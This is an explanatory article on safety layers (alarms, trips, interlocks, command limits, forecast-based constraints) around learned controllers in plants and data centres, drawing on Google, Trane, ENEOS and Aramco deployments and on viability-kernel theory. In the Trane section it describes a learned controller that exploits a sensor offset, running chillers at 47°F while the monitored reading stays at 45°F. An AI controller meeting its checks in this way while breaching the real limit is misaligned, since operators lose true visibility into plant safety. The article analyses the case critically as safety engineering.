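# Fixed safety layers around learned controllers in industrial plants

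## How industrial plants are controlled and protected

A fixed safety layer is a device or program that can refuse, change or override a controller's commands to prevent harm, following rules that engineers set in advance. Refineries, chemical works, gas plants and large cooling stations have relied on such layers for decades. Some plant owners now let programs trained on data, mostly by trial and error, make decisions that an engineer's formula or a person in the control room used to make. Nobody can check beforehand what such a program will do in every situation, so safety depends heavily on the layers around it. These layers are easier to understand once you know how engineers control and protect a plant with no learned controller.

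### From the level gauge to the production plan

A tank between two units of a chemical plant might hold a flammable liquid. Liquid enters through a valve on the filling line and leaves for the next unit, which uses more at some hours than at others. The downstream pump runs dry if the level falls too low, and the tank overflows if it rises too high. Engineers therefore choose a target level, called the setpoint. In *Advanced control using decomposition and simple elements*, Skogestad (2023) defines control as the active use of inputs (the valve) to counteract disturbances (the changing outflow) so that outputs (the level) stay close to their setpoints.

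A sensor measures the level and sends the reading to a controller, which compares it with the setpoint and computes a command. The valve carries out the command, and the sensor measures again. This is a local loop, a fast controller next to the equipment that holds one measured quantity at its setpoint. NIST, the US standards institute, says in its *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023) that the cycle times of control loops range from milliseconds to minutes. "Operational technology" is the industry's term for computers that monitor or act on physical equipment.

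The rule inside most local loops dates from the 1930s. Write e for the setpoint minus the measured level. The command is then

u = u₀ + K·e + (K/T)·∫e dt

where u₀ is a resting value and K and T are numbers that an engineer tunes. The term K·e opens the valve further the more the level falls short. On its own it leaves the level slightly off target, and in the 1920s operators had to correct the resting value by hand. The integral term does that job for them, because it goes on growing for as long as any shortfall remains. Many controllers add a third term that reacts to how fast the error is changing, and the full rule goes by the name of proportional-integral-derivative, or PID, control. It has three tuning numbers, and an engineer with a rough model of the tank can work out on paper how the loop will behave.

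Tanks often have two control loops, one inside the other. In the outer loop, the level controller sends a flow setpoint, in litres per second, to the flow controller in the inner loop, which moves the valve until the measured flow matches. If the pressure in the filling line jumps, the inner loop corrects the flow before the level changes noticeably. This works only if the outer loop is slower than the inner one, and Skogestad's rule of thumb is a factor of at least 4 and preferably 10.

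The factor of 4 between the time constants has two justifications. First, an inner loop that approaches a new setpoint exponentially, with time constant τ₂, covers 1 − e⁻⁴, or about 98 per cent, of the distance in four time constants, so the outer loop can treat the move as finished. Second, a smaller factor makes the two loops oscillate against each other. If the outer loop has time constant τ₁, their combined motion is made up of terms e^(st), where s solves τ₁τ₂s² + τ₁s + 1 = 0. When τ₁ < 4τ₂, the solutions are complex, which means the motion oscillates. At a ratio of about 3 or less, this resonance spoils the control even when everything else is working properly.

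These loops usually run on a programmable logic controller (PLC), an industrial computer that engineers program with logic, timers, counters and PID rules. At a single large site such as a refinery, a distributed control system (DCS) connects many local controllers. It sends them setpoints, collects their measurements and shows operators the state of the plant. Pipelines and power grids, which spread over long distances, use a looser arrangement called supervisory control and data acquisition (SCADA). In NIST's example of a SCADA system, the control centre polls field devices every 5 or 60 seconds and sends new setpoints as needed.

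A supervisory controller chooses setpoints, or which equipment runs, for many local loops at once. It might raise a tank's level setpoint ahead of a busy shift, or switch filling from one pump to another. In some plants, an optimiser above it computes the most profitable steady operating point from feed, product and energy prices. Skogestad remarks that industry usually does without this layer and leaves the economics to people or builds them into the control layer. The site-wide planner, a person or a department with software, sits at the top and decides how much the site will make and when the tank can come out of service for inspection. NIST notes that such outages often need to be scheduled days or weeks ahead.

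The factor of 4 to 10 compounds with each layer. If the flow loop has a time constant of 5 seconds, the level loop should have one of 20 to 50 seconds, the supervisory controller one of roughly 1 to 8 minutes, and the optimiser one of between 5 minutes and well over an hour. Each layer sends a setpoint to the layer below and waits for that layer to settle.

### The Purdue levels

Engineers and security specialists commonly describe this hierarchy with the Purdue model, a scheme of numbered levels. A recent version appears in *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), guidance from the US cybersecurity agency CISA and eight other US and foreign agencies. The table below condenses their table and adds a column for the tank.

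| Level | What belongs there | In the tank example | Uses of AI that the agencies list |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: field devices | Sensors and actuators | Level gauge, filling valve | Source of data for training predictive models |
| 1: local controllers | PLCs, remote terminal units | Level loop and flow loop | Small pre-trained models for spotting anomalies, balancing loads, keeping a known safe state |
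| 2: local supervisory | SCADA, DCS, operators' screens | Supervisory controller, operator's display | Early signs of equipment trouble |
| 3: site-wide supervisory | Manufacturing execution systems, databases of past measurements | Production schedule, record of past levels | Maintenance forecasts, recommendations to operators |
| 4 and 5: enterprise and business networks | Business IT | Orders and deliveries | Workflow, analysis of exported plant data, threat detection |

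Most of the uses in the last column make predictions or give advice. A learned controller at level 2 changes setpoints, which alters how the plant runs.

The levels classify equipment by its place in the control hierarchy and the network it belongs to, not by whether a plant's protection is independent of its control. A PLC that fills the tank and a PLC that stops the filling pump in an emergency would both be at level 1, whether they share a gauge and a power supply or have nothing in common. Their independence matters more than their level in determining what can contain a bad command.

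### Why fast and slow control are separate

Delay is the most obvious reason to keep control close to the equipment. If a sensor reading has to travel to a distant computer before a command comes back, the command may arrive too late, so NIST advises that some systems need their computation as close to the sensors and actuators as possible. Communication can also fail. Most field devices have enough local programming to act without instructions from the control centre, so a tank's local controller can keep holding the last setpoint it received if it loses its link to the supervisory controller.

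Skogestad gives more weight to simplicity, at least within a single plant. Measurements there usually do reach one central place, so distance alone would not force engineers to split up the control. They split it because small loops are simpler and usually good enough. They can tune each loop separately, without a model of how the whole plant interacts, and specify directly how the plant should respond in a given situation. They can also test a flow loop by stepping its setpoint and watching the response, then sign it off before the next loop is built.

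Using separate loops sacrifices some performance. A controller that handles all the variables together can in theory always do at least as well, but the cost of building and maintaining the model it needs has limited its use. Learned controllers are attractive partly because they might achieve some of that gain from data, with less modelling by hand.

### Protection, and why it stands apart

Companies install process control primarily for economic reasons, according to *Control systems*, a guidance page from the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator. The page is undated but comes from the period when parts of the main functional safety standard were still drafts. When assessors estimate the risk of an accident, HSE wants them to count control system failure among the events that could start it, and to give the control system no credit for preventing it.

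Suppose a tank's level gauge freezes at a reading below the setpoint. The level controller computes a shortfall and opens the valve, and its integral term keeps opening it further. The high-level alarm stays silent because it usually relies on the same gauge. The tank is about to overflow, even though everything except the gauge is working as designed. A better controller would not help, since it would use the same false reading; only a device that detects the level independently can stop the filling.

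Control and protection can share sensors, and HSE also lists power supplies, wiring routes, maintenance procedures and staff. It asks designers to state how they achieve independence wherever the two systems meet. Designers used to keep the protective system physically separate, with no connection to the control network. Some newer plants use integrated products that combine both functions, sometimes in one device from one vendor, but NIST notes that the protective part must still meet the same safety standard.

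In a fuel storage tank, the layers of protection usually act in order as the level rises. *Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites*, British guidance written after a petrol tank at the Buncefield depot overflowed and the vapour exploded in 2005, defines the levels from the top down. Engineers first fix the overfill level, at which liquid escapes or the tank is damaged. Below it they set a high-high level, then a high level for the alarm, then the normal fill level. Each gap must be large enough for people or machines to respond in time. For the worst case, the gap is the fastest possible rate of rise multiplied by the longest time needed to notice the rise, work out the cause and stop the flow.

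Ordinary control is the first layer and should keep the level at or below normal fill. If it fails, an alarm alerts the operator to take timely action, such as closing a valve by hand. The alarm does not replace control, and under the fuel storage guidance, filling should stop before the alarm sounds.

If the operator responds too late or the alarm never sounds, the independent high-high device sets off a trip, which is an automatic action that stops equipment or moves it to a predefined state. For the tank, the trip stops the pump and closes the inlet. This leaves the tank in a safe state, meaning a condition in which it can remain without harm. The sensors, logic and valves that carry out trips make up the safety instrumented system. Plants also have interlocks, which act earlier by blocking commands that could start a hazard. For example, an interlock can block the command to open the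 filling valve while the tank is out of service. An interlock releases automatically once the condition has cleared, while a trip normally stays in force until someone resets it.

The devices that act after the trip need no computer. A relief valve on a pressurised vessel opens when the pressure inside overcomes a spring. It does little for an overfilled open storage tank, where the next barrier is containment. A wall around the tank, called a bund, holds the spilled liquid, and further barriers beyond it keep a spill from leaving the site. Containment reduces the damage after a release, so regulators do not accept it as a reason to neglect the earlier layers. According to *The Buncefield Investigation*, a British government document on the response to the accident, the Health and Safety Executive put overfill protection among its first priorities, while the environmental regulators addressed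 the bund walls and floors and the containment beyond them.

### Learned controllers

A learned controller makes decisions using a model fitted to data or trained by trial and error, while older controllers follow rules that engineers wrote. Most of the learned controllers discussed here are trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, in a simulator or on the plant itself, and receives a score after each one. The score might be higher for using less energy, for example. The program then adjusts the numbers inside a neural network so that actions leading to a higher total score over time become more likely. After training, the network takes in measurements and outputs commands.

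Set beside the PID rule, the difference is plain enough. Someone can read K and T, and nobody can read a large network in that way. The comparison with model predictive control, the most advanced method in wide industrial use, is closer. A model predictive controller holds an explicit model of the plant. At each step it searches for the series of moves that minimises a cost such as

J = Σ [Q·(yₖ − yₛ)² + R·(Δuₖ)²]

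where yₖ is the predicted level k steps ahead, yₛ the setpoint, Δuₖ the change in the command, and Q and R weights that set accuracy against abrupt valve movement. It carries out the first move, measures again and repeats the calculation. Refineries and petrochemical plants had made this common practice by the end of the 1980s.

The boundary between predictive and learned controllers is a little blurred, because the model in a predictive controller is often fitted to data from experiments on the plant. But engineers write the predictive controller's objective and limits themselves, and they can inspect the predictions behind a particular move. In a network trained by reinforcement learning, the model, the objective and the limits are all mixed together in one set of weights, so an engineer can't look up a line of the program to find out whether it will ever command a valve fully open when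 the tank is nearly full.

*Machine Learning for Process Control of (Bio)Chemical Processes* (2023) describes how a learned model can replace the optimiser by supplying setpoints, or replace the predictive controller by supplying a control law. In both cases the local loops, alarm, trip and bund can stay in place. In its old guidance, the British regulator gave one sentence to learning systems in direct control of a process, calling this novel and asking for an adequate assessment of the risks. It wrote the rest of the guidance for controllers whose failures engineers could list and estimate. It is harder to say whether the same protective layers can also contain a controller whose failures nobody can list. That depends first on what plant owners let the controller decide.

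## What learned controllers are allowed to decide in working plants

Plant owners give learned controllers one of three degrees of authority. At the lowest, the controller only recommends. It might suggest a new level setpoint for a tank, which takes effect only when an operator enters it. At the middle degree, the controller writes the setpoint itself, and the level and flow loops still move the filling valve. At the highest, the controller sets the valve opening directly. No local loop then corrects the flow, so if the pressure in the filling line jumps, the flow stays wrong until the controller's next decision.

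How directly a controller acts on equipment is separate from how much of the plant it can reach. A program that moves two valves on one column has more direct authority than one that picks setpoints for a whole cooling plant, but it may be able to do less damage. For each deployment, it helps to know what kind of command the controller sends, how many things it commands, and what stands between the command and the equipment.

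### Google's data centres: from advice to control

*Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (Jadhav and Liu, 2026) estimates that cooling takes 30 to 40 per cent of a data centre's electricity. Mistakes in cooling can disrupt services even when no learned controller is involved. *DCoPilot* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes how people misconfigured the chilled-water system during a planned upgrade at an Equinix data centre in Singapore in October 2023. The servers overheated and bank services went down.

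Google began by using learned models to make recommendations. Engineers at Google and its AI laboratory, DeepMind, collected records of temperatures, power, pump speeds and setpoints from thousands of sensors (InfoQ, 2016). They trained a group of neural networks on these records to predict the average future power usage effectiveness (PUE), which is the energy entering the building divided by the energy reaching the computers. A data centre that used no energy for cooling or other overheads would have a PUE of 1. *DeepMind AI Reduces Google Data Centre Cooling Bill by 40%* (Evans and Gao, 2016) announced the saving.

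The operators found that carrying out the recommendations by hand took too much effort and supervision, and they asked whether they could have the savings without the work. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes the controller Google built in response, which ran the cooling in several data centres by itself. Every five minutes, a program in the cloud takes a snapshot of the cooling system, and neural networks predict how different combinations of actions would affect energy use and temperature. The program discards the combinations that violate its safety constraints and sends the data centre the remaining one with the lowest predicted energy use. The local control system checks it again before carrying it out.

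Gamble and Gao do not list the actions, which were probably setpoints. *Data center cooling using model-predictive control*, a 2018 Google paper by Lazic, Lu and colleagues, describes DeepMind's earlier work as adjusting the temperature of the water leaving the cooling tower and the setpoints for injecting chilled water. The five-minute cycle also suggests setpoints, since a loop that holds a flow or a pressure usually has to react much faster.

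Google put eight safety mechanisms around the controller, two of which act before a command reaches the equipment. First, the program estimates its confidence in each possible action and drops those with low confidence. Then the chosen actions have to pass two checks. In the cloud, the program compares them with constraints that the data centre's operators wrote. On site, the local control system compares the incoming instructions with its own constraints.

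The local check is more valuable because it runs on a different system, next to the plant. If someone loads a faulty model in the cloud, or an instruction arrives garbled, the local system can still reject any instruction that breaks its rules. The cloud check gives a weaker guarantee, and part of it probably depends on the neural networks, since a rule about future temperature needs a forecast. Two checks also help only if at least one list of rules covers the danger. If the operators left the same limit out of both lists, a command that exceeds it passes both checks. Gamble and Gao don't publish either list.

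The remaining six mechanisms apply while the controller runs and when it stops. The cloud program and the plant stay in constant communication, and a monitor checks for broken constraints. When it finds one, the plant switches automatically to a neutral state, smoothly enough that the equipment's settings don't jump. The conventional rules serve as a backup, and operators can override the controller at any time. Google also restricted the controller to a narrower operating range than it might have allowed, accepting smaller savings.

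Gamble and Gao report an average energy saving of about 30 per cent, up from 12 per cent when the controller went live nine months earlier. The saving is the drop in energy used per unit of cooling compared with performance before the controller took over. This is weaker evidence than a side-by-side trial, because any other change in those months, such as in the equipment or the server load, would also affect the figure.

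Jadhav and Liu write that the 40 per cent claim of 2016 was criticised for lacking peer review and reproducibility, and they attribute the criticism to Lazic and colleagues. That attribution looks doubtful, because the introduction to Lazic and colleagues' paper presents DeepMind's work as a successful demonstration. The criticism is still fair, because Google made both announcements in blog posts, and the one by Gamble and Gao doesn't include the data needed to repeat the calculation.

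It is also unclear whether the controller used reinforcement learning. ITPro's *Google hands over data centre cooling controls to AI* said it did, but Gamble and Gao never use the term. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, declines to count it until a public primary source establishes that it used reinforcement learning and not predictive control. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*, by Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022), many of them from DeepMind and Google, is a partial source. It describes their own algorithm as reinforcement learning and calls it similar to the one in Google's data centres.

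It may not matter much whether these systems are called predictive control or reinforcement learning. Lazic and colleagues put predictive control in their title and still call the work an application of reinforcement learning. In all these systems, a program picks the action with the best forecast, and the important fact for safety is that it fits the forecast to data.

### The trials with Trane

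The paper by Luo and colleagues is one of the best published accounts of a learned controller in a working plant. DeepMind and Google ran the trials with Trane, which supplies building management systems. The trials took place at a chiller plant that cools several buildings on a university campus and at a building with a shopping centre, restaurants, flats and a clinic. A chiller is a large refrigeration machine that cools water. Pumps send the cold water to the building, and cooling towers release the heat outdoors. Normally a set of hand-written rules, called the sequence of operations, determines which machines run and at what setpoints.

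The learned controller took over these choices. Every five minutes it read 50 measurements and set 12 quantities, including the water temperature of each chiller (between 40 and 52°F), the flow through the condenser pumps and the number of cooling towers in use. Local control loops still brought the equipment to its setpoints.

1. The program generates candidate actions. Even a coarse grid over the 12 quantities gives about 10 million combinations. Applying 59 constraints on the action itself, such as a maximum for a chiller's setpoint, leaves roughly 100,000.
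2. Ten neural networks forecast what each candidate would do over the next 15 minutes. They predict the average power use and, for each of 24 constraints on measurements, the highest or lowest value that the measurement would reach. The networks share one design but start from different random weights, so they tend to disagree where data are scarce.
3. For each constrained measurement, the program takes the mean μ and the standard deviation σ of the ten forecasts. If the limit is a maximum u, the candidate survives only when μ + ασ ≤ u. The team set α to 1.
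4. The program usually picks the survivor with the lowest energy forecast, after adding a penalty for disagreement between the networks. In 5 per cent of decisions it explores, which means that it draws at random from the survivors and favours those with promising but uncertain forecasts. This produces more varied data for training.
5. The building management system runs its own safety checks on the chosen action and can change it before passing it to the equipment.

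The networks retrained every day on the data collected so far. A chiller should not switch on and off more than once in two hours, so deciding whether to stop one requires looking two hours ahead, but the forecast covered only 15 minutes. The team therefore wrote ordinary rules for the number of running chillers and left the other settings to the networks. The controller did not choose the order in which chillers start, because the effects of that order take weeks to appear.

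Weather and occupancy affect a building's energy use regardless of what controls the chillers, so Luo and colleagues alternated daily between the learned controller and the conventional rules for about three months at each site. They discarded the two hours after each changeover and compared only hours with similar outdoor temperature and cooling load. The learned controller used about 9 per cent less energy at one site and 13 per cent less at the other. Trane had tuned the conventional rules beforehand, so the savings might be larger at a plant with poorly tuned rules. The controller did best in cool weather and at low load, because on hot, busy days the machines run near capacity and it has few choices to make.

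These figures rest on a much better comparison than Google's 30 per cent does, so Google's higher figure does not mean that its controller was better.

The safety result is harder to interpret. The learned controller met the 24 constraints on measurements most of the time, and Luo and colleagues describe its violation rate as comparable to that of the conventional rules. Some constraints were so tight that both controllers violated them. The team had accepted a small amount of violation from the start, which is reasonable when the usual consequence is a stuffy room but would be unacceptable for the overfill level of a tank.

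#### Conflicting limits, drifting sensors and dirty pipes

Facility managers can look at a situation and tell whether something is wrong, but writing down every such judgement in advance as an inequality was new to them. The resulting constraints interacted in ways nobody had foreseen, and at some steps they excluded every candidate action, so the controller produced none. At other times the team noticed the conventional rule-based controller doing something that the learned controller would have done if the constraints had allowed it. Trane then relaxed the constraint. The constraints were fixed in the sense that no network could change them, but people kept revising them during the trials, partly to improve performance.

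Sensors also caused problems. Some stuck at one value, some jumped, and some reported in different units from the constants in the constraints. A unit mismatch has nothing to do with learning, but it can disable a rule without anyone noticing. If an engineer sets a maximum water temperature of 45, meaning Fahrenheit, and the sensor reports Celsius, the rule won't trigger until the water reaches 113°F.

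Temperature sensor readings also drift slowly, then jump back when a technician recalibrates the sensor. In one case, the sensor inside a chiller read 2°F higher than the sensor on the main supply pipe, where the limit was 45°F. The controller learned to set the chiller to 47°F, which still gave a reading of 45°F on the main pipe. Luo and colleagues count this as an improvement, and they are right if the chiller's sensor was the faulty one. If the main pipe's sensor was faulty, the water really was at 47°F, and the controller exceeded the limit without any violation appearing in the data.

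The plant itself changes too. Heat exchangers gradually lose efficiency through fouling, the buildup of scale, dirt, corrosion and bacterial films over months or years, and regain it at once when cleaned. Several times during the trials, engineers also modified the software that turns the controller's actions into equipment commands. Each change makes older training data a little less relevant. Daily retraining helps the networks adapt, but at five-minute intervals a day yields only about 300 examples.

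#### When the conventional rules take back control

The conventional rules ran the plant by default, and the learned controller took over only after an operator of the building management system flipped a switch. Control returned to the rules automatically if a constraint was violated by more than a tolerable amount, or if the controller produced no action because of a software bug or conflicting constraints. The DeepMind and Google team or Trane could also switch the controller off if its recommendations made them uneasy, and Trane then had to flip the switch again before the controller could resume.

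When a violation triggers the automatic return to conventional control, the limit has already been crossed. That is acceptable for room comfort, because the conventional rules can cool the building down again. The tank, however, would already be overflowing when the fallback controller took over.

### Constraints that rest on a forecast

The 59 constraints on actions do not offer the same protection as the 24 constraints on measurements. A program can check exactly whether a chiller setpoint exceeds its maximum, however good or bad the networks are. But the networks have to predict whether the supply water will stay below its limit for the next 15 minutes, so that check depends on their accuracy.

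Let c be the highest temperature that the water will in fact reach. The program ensures that μ + ασ ≤ u. The building needs c ≤ u, and this follows if

c − μ ≤ ασ

so the forecast must not be too low by more than the margin. Luo and colleagues are open about the condition. They designed the controller to satisfy these constraints if the prediction model is correct, and they considered a guarantee impossible.

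The condition could fail because σ measures how much the networks disagree, not how wrong they are. Ten networks that learn from the same records can all make the same mistake. Something close to this happened early in the project. The conventional rules had left many settings unchanged throughout the historical data, so the networks could predict well while ignoring those settings, and the usual measure of accuracy did not reveal the problem. A network with this fault forecasts the same temperature for every candidate action, so it cannot distinguish safe actions from dangerous ones.

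The team found the problem by changing one setting at a time and comparing the networks' response with what engineers expected, for example that running two chillers at low load wastes energy. They eventually built a few dozen of these expected relationships into a test that each new model had to do well on before deployment. They also chose the networks' inputs by hand and trained only on data from the learned controller's own operation, although the conventional rules had produced about ten times as much. These repairs are sensible, but the test shows that the networks respond properly only in the situations that someone thought to include.

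Warmer chilled water usually takes less energy to produce, so the permitted candidate that uses the least energy often lies at the temperature limit, as in the 47°F example. A search through 100,000 candidates will also tend to find those whose temperature the networks underestimate. Even if the forecast errors followed a normal distribution and σ measured their spread correctly, a candidate exactly at the limit would exceed it about 16 per cent of the time when α is 1.

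Rawat calls this margin the guardrail and adds that the conventional rules cover the case where no safe action remains. They do so only when the networks predict trouble for every candidate action. If the networks wrongly predict that an action is safe, the controller continues, and only the checks outside the networks can help. A learned constraint is therefore part of the controller and cannot count as a safety layer around it. The table shows what each check in the Trane trials depends on.

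| Check | Does it use a learned forecast? | What has to be right |
|---|---|---|
| 59 constraints on actions | No | The limits, and any measurements that appear in them |
| 24 constraints on measurements | Yes | The forecast for the action that the program picks |
| Building system's own checks | No | The system's rules, which Luo and colleagues do not list |
| Return to the conventional rules after a violation | No | The sensor that shows the violation, and enough time to recover |

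### Moving valves directly

Lazic and colleagues let a learned controller directly set the fan speed and valve opening of every air handling unit on the server floor of a large Google data centre, once every 30 seconds. Many dozens of these units blow air over pipes of cold water, and the controller replaced the PID loop that normally controls each one. It used a linear model of the floor, which the team fitted to data from three hours of deliberate random changes.

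Random changes on a floor full of running servers need some restraint. If u(t) is a fan speed or valve opening at step t, the next value was

u(t+1) = max(u_min, min(u_max, u(t) + v)), with v drawn at random between −Δ and Δ

The team kept two command limits when it handed control to the model. The command had to stay between u_min and u_max, and it could not change by more than Δ in one step. Command limits are fixed bounds on a single command or on how fast it may change, and they hold even if the model's output is nonsense.

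They do not directly limit the temperature of the servers, though. The optimisation penalises missing the targets for temperature and air pressure. Whether every permitted combination of fan and valve settings keeps the servers cool depends on how well the team chose the ranges, which it took from past operation. Similarly, a cap on the tank's valve opening limits how fast the level can rise but doesn't stop it rising.

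Lazic and colleagues also fitted a model to a week of ordinary records from the PID loops, 56 times as much data as the three hours of exploration. The controller that used this model cost about 7 per cent more to run and kept less closely to its targets. The PID loops had worked in such a narrow range that their records showed little about the effects of other commands. Luo and colleagues had much the same problem with their historical data.

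#### A distillation column in Japan

ENEOS Materials, a Japanese maker of synthetic rubber, uses a learned controller on a distillation column that purifies butadiene, one of its raw materials. *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, a Control Global article sponsored by the control-system supplier Yokogawa, describes the project. Operators used to adjust two valves about every 15 minutes to keep the liquid level steady while recovering as much waste heat as possible. ENEOS chose this problem because conventional control had not fully solved it, and the company did not want to replace loops that already worked.

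Yokogawa had tried the algorithm on a control training system in 2019 and on a simulated plant in 2020, according to Digital Refining's *Yokogawa and JSR use AI to autonomously control a chemical plant*. (JSR owned the business before ENEOS.) For the column, engineers built a simulator from plant data and trained the controller on it. They trained it further whenever its behaviour was hard to explain or its energy benefit was unclear. Operators then spent six months reviewing its recommendations and manually entering those they accepted. The controller acted on its own only after this review, so it went from the lowest degree of authority to the highest on the same column.

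Between 17 January and 21 February 2022, the controller ran the column continuously for 35 days without a manual takeover or any off-specification product. The test resumed after a maintenance shutdown, and in March 2023 the companies announced that ENEOS would formally adopt the controller. Yokogawa (2023) claims a 40 per cent cut in steam use and carbon dioxide emissions compared with manual control. This is the companies' own figure, and it refers only to the steam previously used to maintain the liquid level. Yokogawa also reports that the same model stayed in use after the plant was modified during the shutdown.

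ENEOS placed rule-based limits around the controller and kept the distributed control system's existing alarms, interlocks and other safety systems active. Operators can stop the controller and return to conventional operation. Yoshiro Sakura, a manager at the company, said "the AI model was never the only safety barrier". This is the right principle, but Control Global's article does not identify the interlocks, give the limits or mention whether any of them has its own gauge. If an alarm shared a level gauge with the learned controller and the reading froze, neither would detect a change in level.

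#### A gas plant in Saudi Arabia

In October 2025, Yokogawa announced a larger installation at the Fadhili gas plant, owned by the Saudi oil company Aramco. A solution of chemicals called amines absorbs any carbon dioxide and poisonous hydrogen sulphide in the raw natural gas. Heat from steam then drives these gases out of the solution so the plant can reuse it. Several coordinated learned controllers now run this process directly.

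Yokogawa (2025) reports that amine and steam use fell by 10 to 15 per cent and power use by about 5 per cent. These are initial company figures, and a detailed evaluation was still under way when they were announced. Engineers trained the controllers on a simulator, introduced them in three phases and connected them to Yokogawa's production control system to use the plant's existing safety functions. The announcement does not specify which valves or setpoints the controllers change, or which interlocks can stop them. This omission is frustrating because a mistake in handling hydrogen sulphide could do far more harm than a mistake in cooling a shopping centre.

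### What nobody has tested in public

Offline reinforcement learning trains a controller entirely on records of past operation, which avoids risky experiments on the running plant. Jadhav and Liu cite a 2025 paper by Zhan and colleagues that reports energy savings of 14 to 21 per cent from this method in a production data centre, and Li and colleagues cite the same range. The drawback, which also troubled both Google teams, is that sensible operators rarely issue strange commands, so the records contain very little about the commands a safety layer most needs to catch.

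*Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026), a review, reports that field evidence generally lags behind algorithm development. It cites a field study in which performance degraded as conditions changed and warns that simplified assumptions about load or occupancy make simulated results look too good.

Rawat suggests that a convincing account of a deployment should document what the program controlled, how it reached production, which guardrails and fallbacks surrounded it, and how people measured its effect. The Trane trials meet this standard, but Yokogawa's announcements meet only part of it. An account can meet the standard without showing that anyone tested the guardrails, which is an important omission for safety.

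None of the accounts from Google, the Trane trials, ENEOS or Fadhili reports a test of the safety layer against a failing controller. Luo and colleagues come closest. The conventional rules took over from their controller on some occasions during live operation, so the switch worked at least some of the time, and the team used those occasions to track down faults in the data. They do not report how often this happened, how far the plant had strayed, or whether the building system's checks ever stopped a dangerous action that the networks had approved.

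Long service without trouble is limited evidence of safety. Sakura reports more than four years at ENEOS without problems related to the model. If such problems occurred at random with a constant average rate of r per year, the chance of seeing none in four years would be e^(−4r). That chance is still 5 per cent at r = 0.75, so a clean four-year record cannot exclude, at 95 per cent confidence, a rate of one problem every 16 months. If the controller never sent a dangerous command, the record also provides no evidence about whether the limits and interlocks would have stopped one.

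Engineers could test the safety layers directly without endangering a plant, because Yokogawa already had simulators of both the column and the gas plant. They could disconnect the learned controller, send the most harmful command that the limits allow at every step, and see whether the remaining layers keep the simulated plant out of danger. They could then repeat the test with a frozen gauge or a fouled heat exchanger. The result would depend on how accurate the simulator is outside normal operation, but it would provide some evidence about the layers, which years of good performance by the controller cannot.

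## The argument that a fixed safety layer can bound any controller

If a safety layer keeps the plant within its limits even when every command is the most harmful one permitted, it will do so with any controller, so nobody needs to understand the controller. Control theory includes an argument that such a layer can exist. The argument is valid, but a plant owner who relies on it is also relying on all five of its premises about the plant and the layer.

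### Limits on commands and limits on the plant

A limit on the controller's commands can cap how fast a tank fills but not how full it gets. A limit on the level itself acts too late, because once the level reaches the rim, the valve can't close before the tank overflows.

Engineers therefore need a stricter boundary inside the limits, around the safe set. This set contains the plant states from which the available actions can keep the plant within its limits indefinitely. A nearly full tank with its inlet wide open may be within its limits but outside the safe set, because no available action can stop it from overflowing.

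To define this exactly, write x for the state of the plant, u for the command and w for any disturbance outside the controller's influence, such as a change in the tank's outflow. The next state is f(x, u, w). Let K be the states within the limits, U the available commands and W the possible disturbances. A set S inside K is controlled invariant if

for every x in S there is a u in U such that f(x, u, w) is in S for every w in W.

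The safe set is the largest such S. The command may depend on the current state, but it has to work against every possible disturbance.

Bertsekas (1972), in *Infinite-Time Reachability of State-Space Regions by Using Feedback Control*, stated this condition and showed that the largest such set consists of exactly the states from which control can succeed forever. A year earlier, Bertsekas and Rhodes (1971), in *On the Minimax Reachability of Target Sets and Target Tubes*, had studied how to hold a state in a chosen region when the observations are disturbed as well. The French mathematician Jean-Pierre Aubin developed a parallel theory, and *Ecosystem Viable Yields* (2011) credits his 1991 work for its name for the safe set, the viability kernel. Aubin and Frankowska (1992), in *Set-Valued Analysis, Viability Theory and Partial Differential Inclusions*, define it as the states from which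 at least one path stays within the constraints. *VBOC* (2023), a paper on robot arms, writes it for a system that moves in steps:

V = {x₀ in K : there are commands u₀, u₁, … in U such that every xᵢ is in K}

This version has no w, so it describes a plant without disturbances. For such a plant, the viability kernel and the largest controlled invariant set are the same, as *A Modified Riccati Transformation for Decentralized Computation of the Viability Kernel* (2013) notes.

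The definition also gives a way to compute the set. The procedure starts with all the states within the limits. It removes each state from which no command is sure to keep the plant among the remaining states for one more step, and repeats this until there are no more states to remove. This always ends when there are finitely many states, but it can give the wrong set when there are infinitely many. Bertsekas constructs a system that control can hold within its limits for any number of steps chosen beforehand, but not forever. He also gives a condition that rules out such cases, which is that the sets involved are compact.

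### Working out the safe set of a tank

For example, a storage tank might have a cross-section of 2 m² and overflow at 3 m. The inflow q is at most 0.02 m³/s, and the outflow may stop at any moment. The inlet valve starts to close 10 seconds after the order and then takes 60 seconds to close from full flow, at a constant rate. A valve this slow is realistic. *Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites* says some sites have to limit how fast a valve closes, because an abrupt stop can cause damaging pressure surges in the pipeline upstream.

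The worst case is that the outflow has stopped. During the 10 seconds of delay, 10q cubic metres flow in, which raises the level by 5q metres. The valve then closes over 3,000q seconds, during which the flow averages q/2. That adds 1,500q² cubic metres, or 750q² metres of level. After the order to close, the level therefore rises by

5q + 750q² metres.

| Inflow when closing is ordered (m³/s) | Time until the valve is shut (s) | Further rise (m) | Latest level at which to order closing (m) |
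|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 25 | 0.044 | 2.956 |
| 0.010 | 40 | 0.125 | 2.875 |
| 0.015 | 55 | 0.244 | 2.756 |
| 0.020 | 70 | 0.400 | 2.600 |

With h for the level, the tank is in the safe set when h + 5q + 750q² ≤ 3. (Strictly, the state should also record how long ago someone ordered the valve to close, since a tank at 2.7 m with the valve already closing may be perfectly safe.)

The command limit, by contrast, is q ≤ 0.02, which permits full inflow at any level. Suppose the tank is at 2.8 m and filling at half flow. This state is inside the safe set, because closing the valve now would leave the level at 2.925 m. The controller then commands full flow, which the command limit allows. If the inflow reaches 0.02 m³/s before the order to close, the tank will spill at least 0.4 m³.

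Whether a command is safe depends on the state in which the controller sends it. *On exploration requirements for learning safety constraints* (2021) defines the set of state-command pairs that lead back into the viability kernel. A controller is safe if and only if it stays within this set, so any rule based on the command alone must either allow some dangerous commands or forbid some harmless ones.

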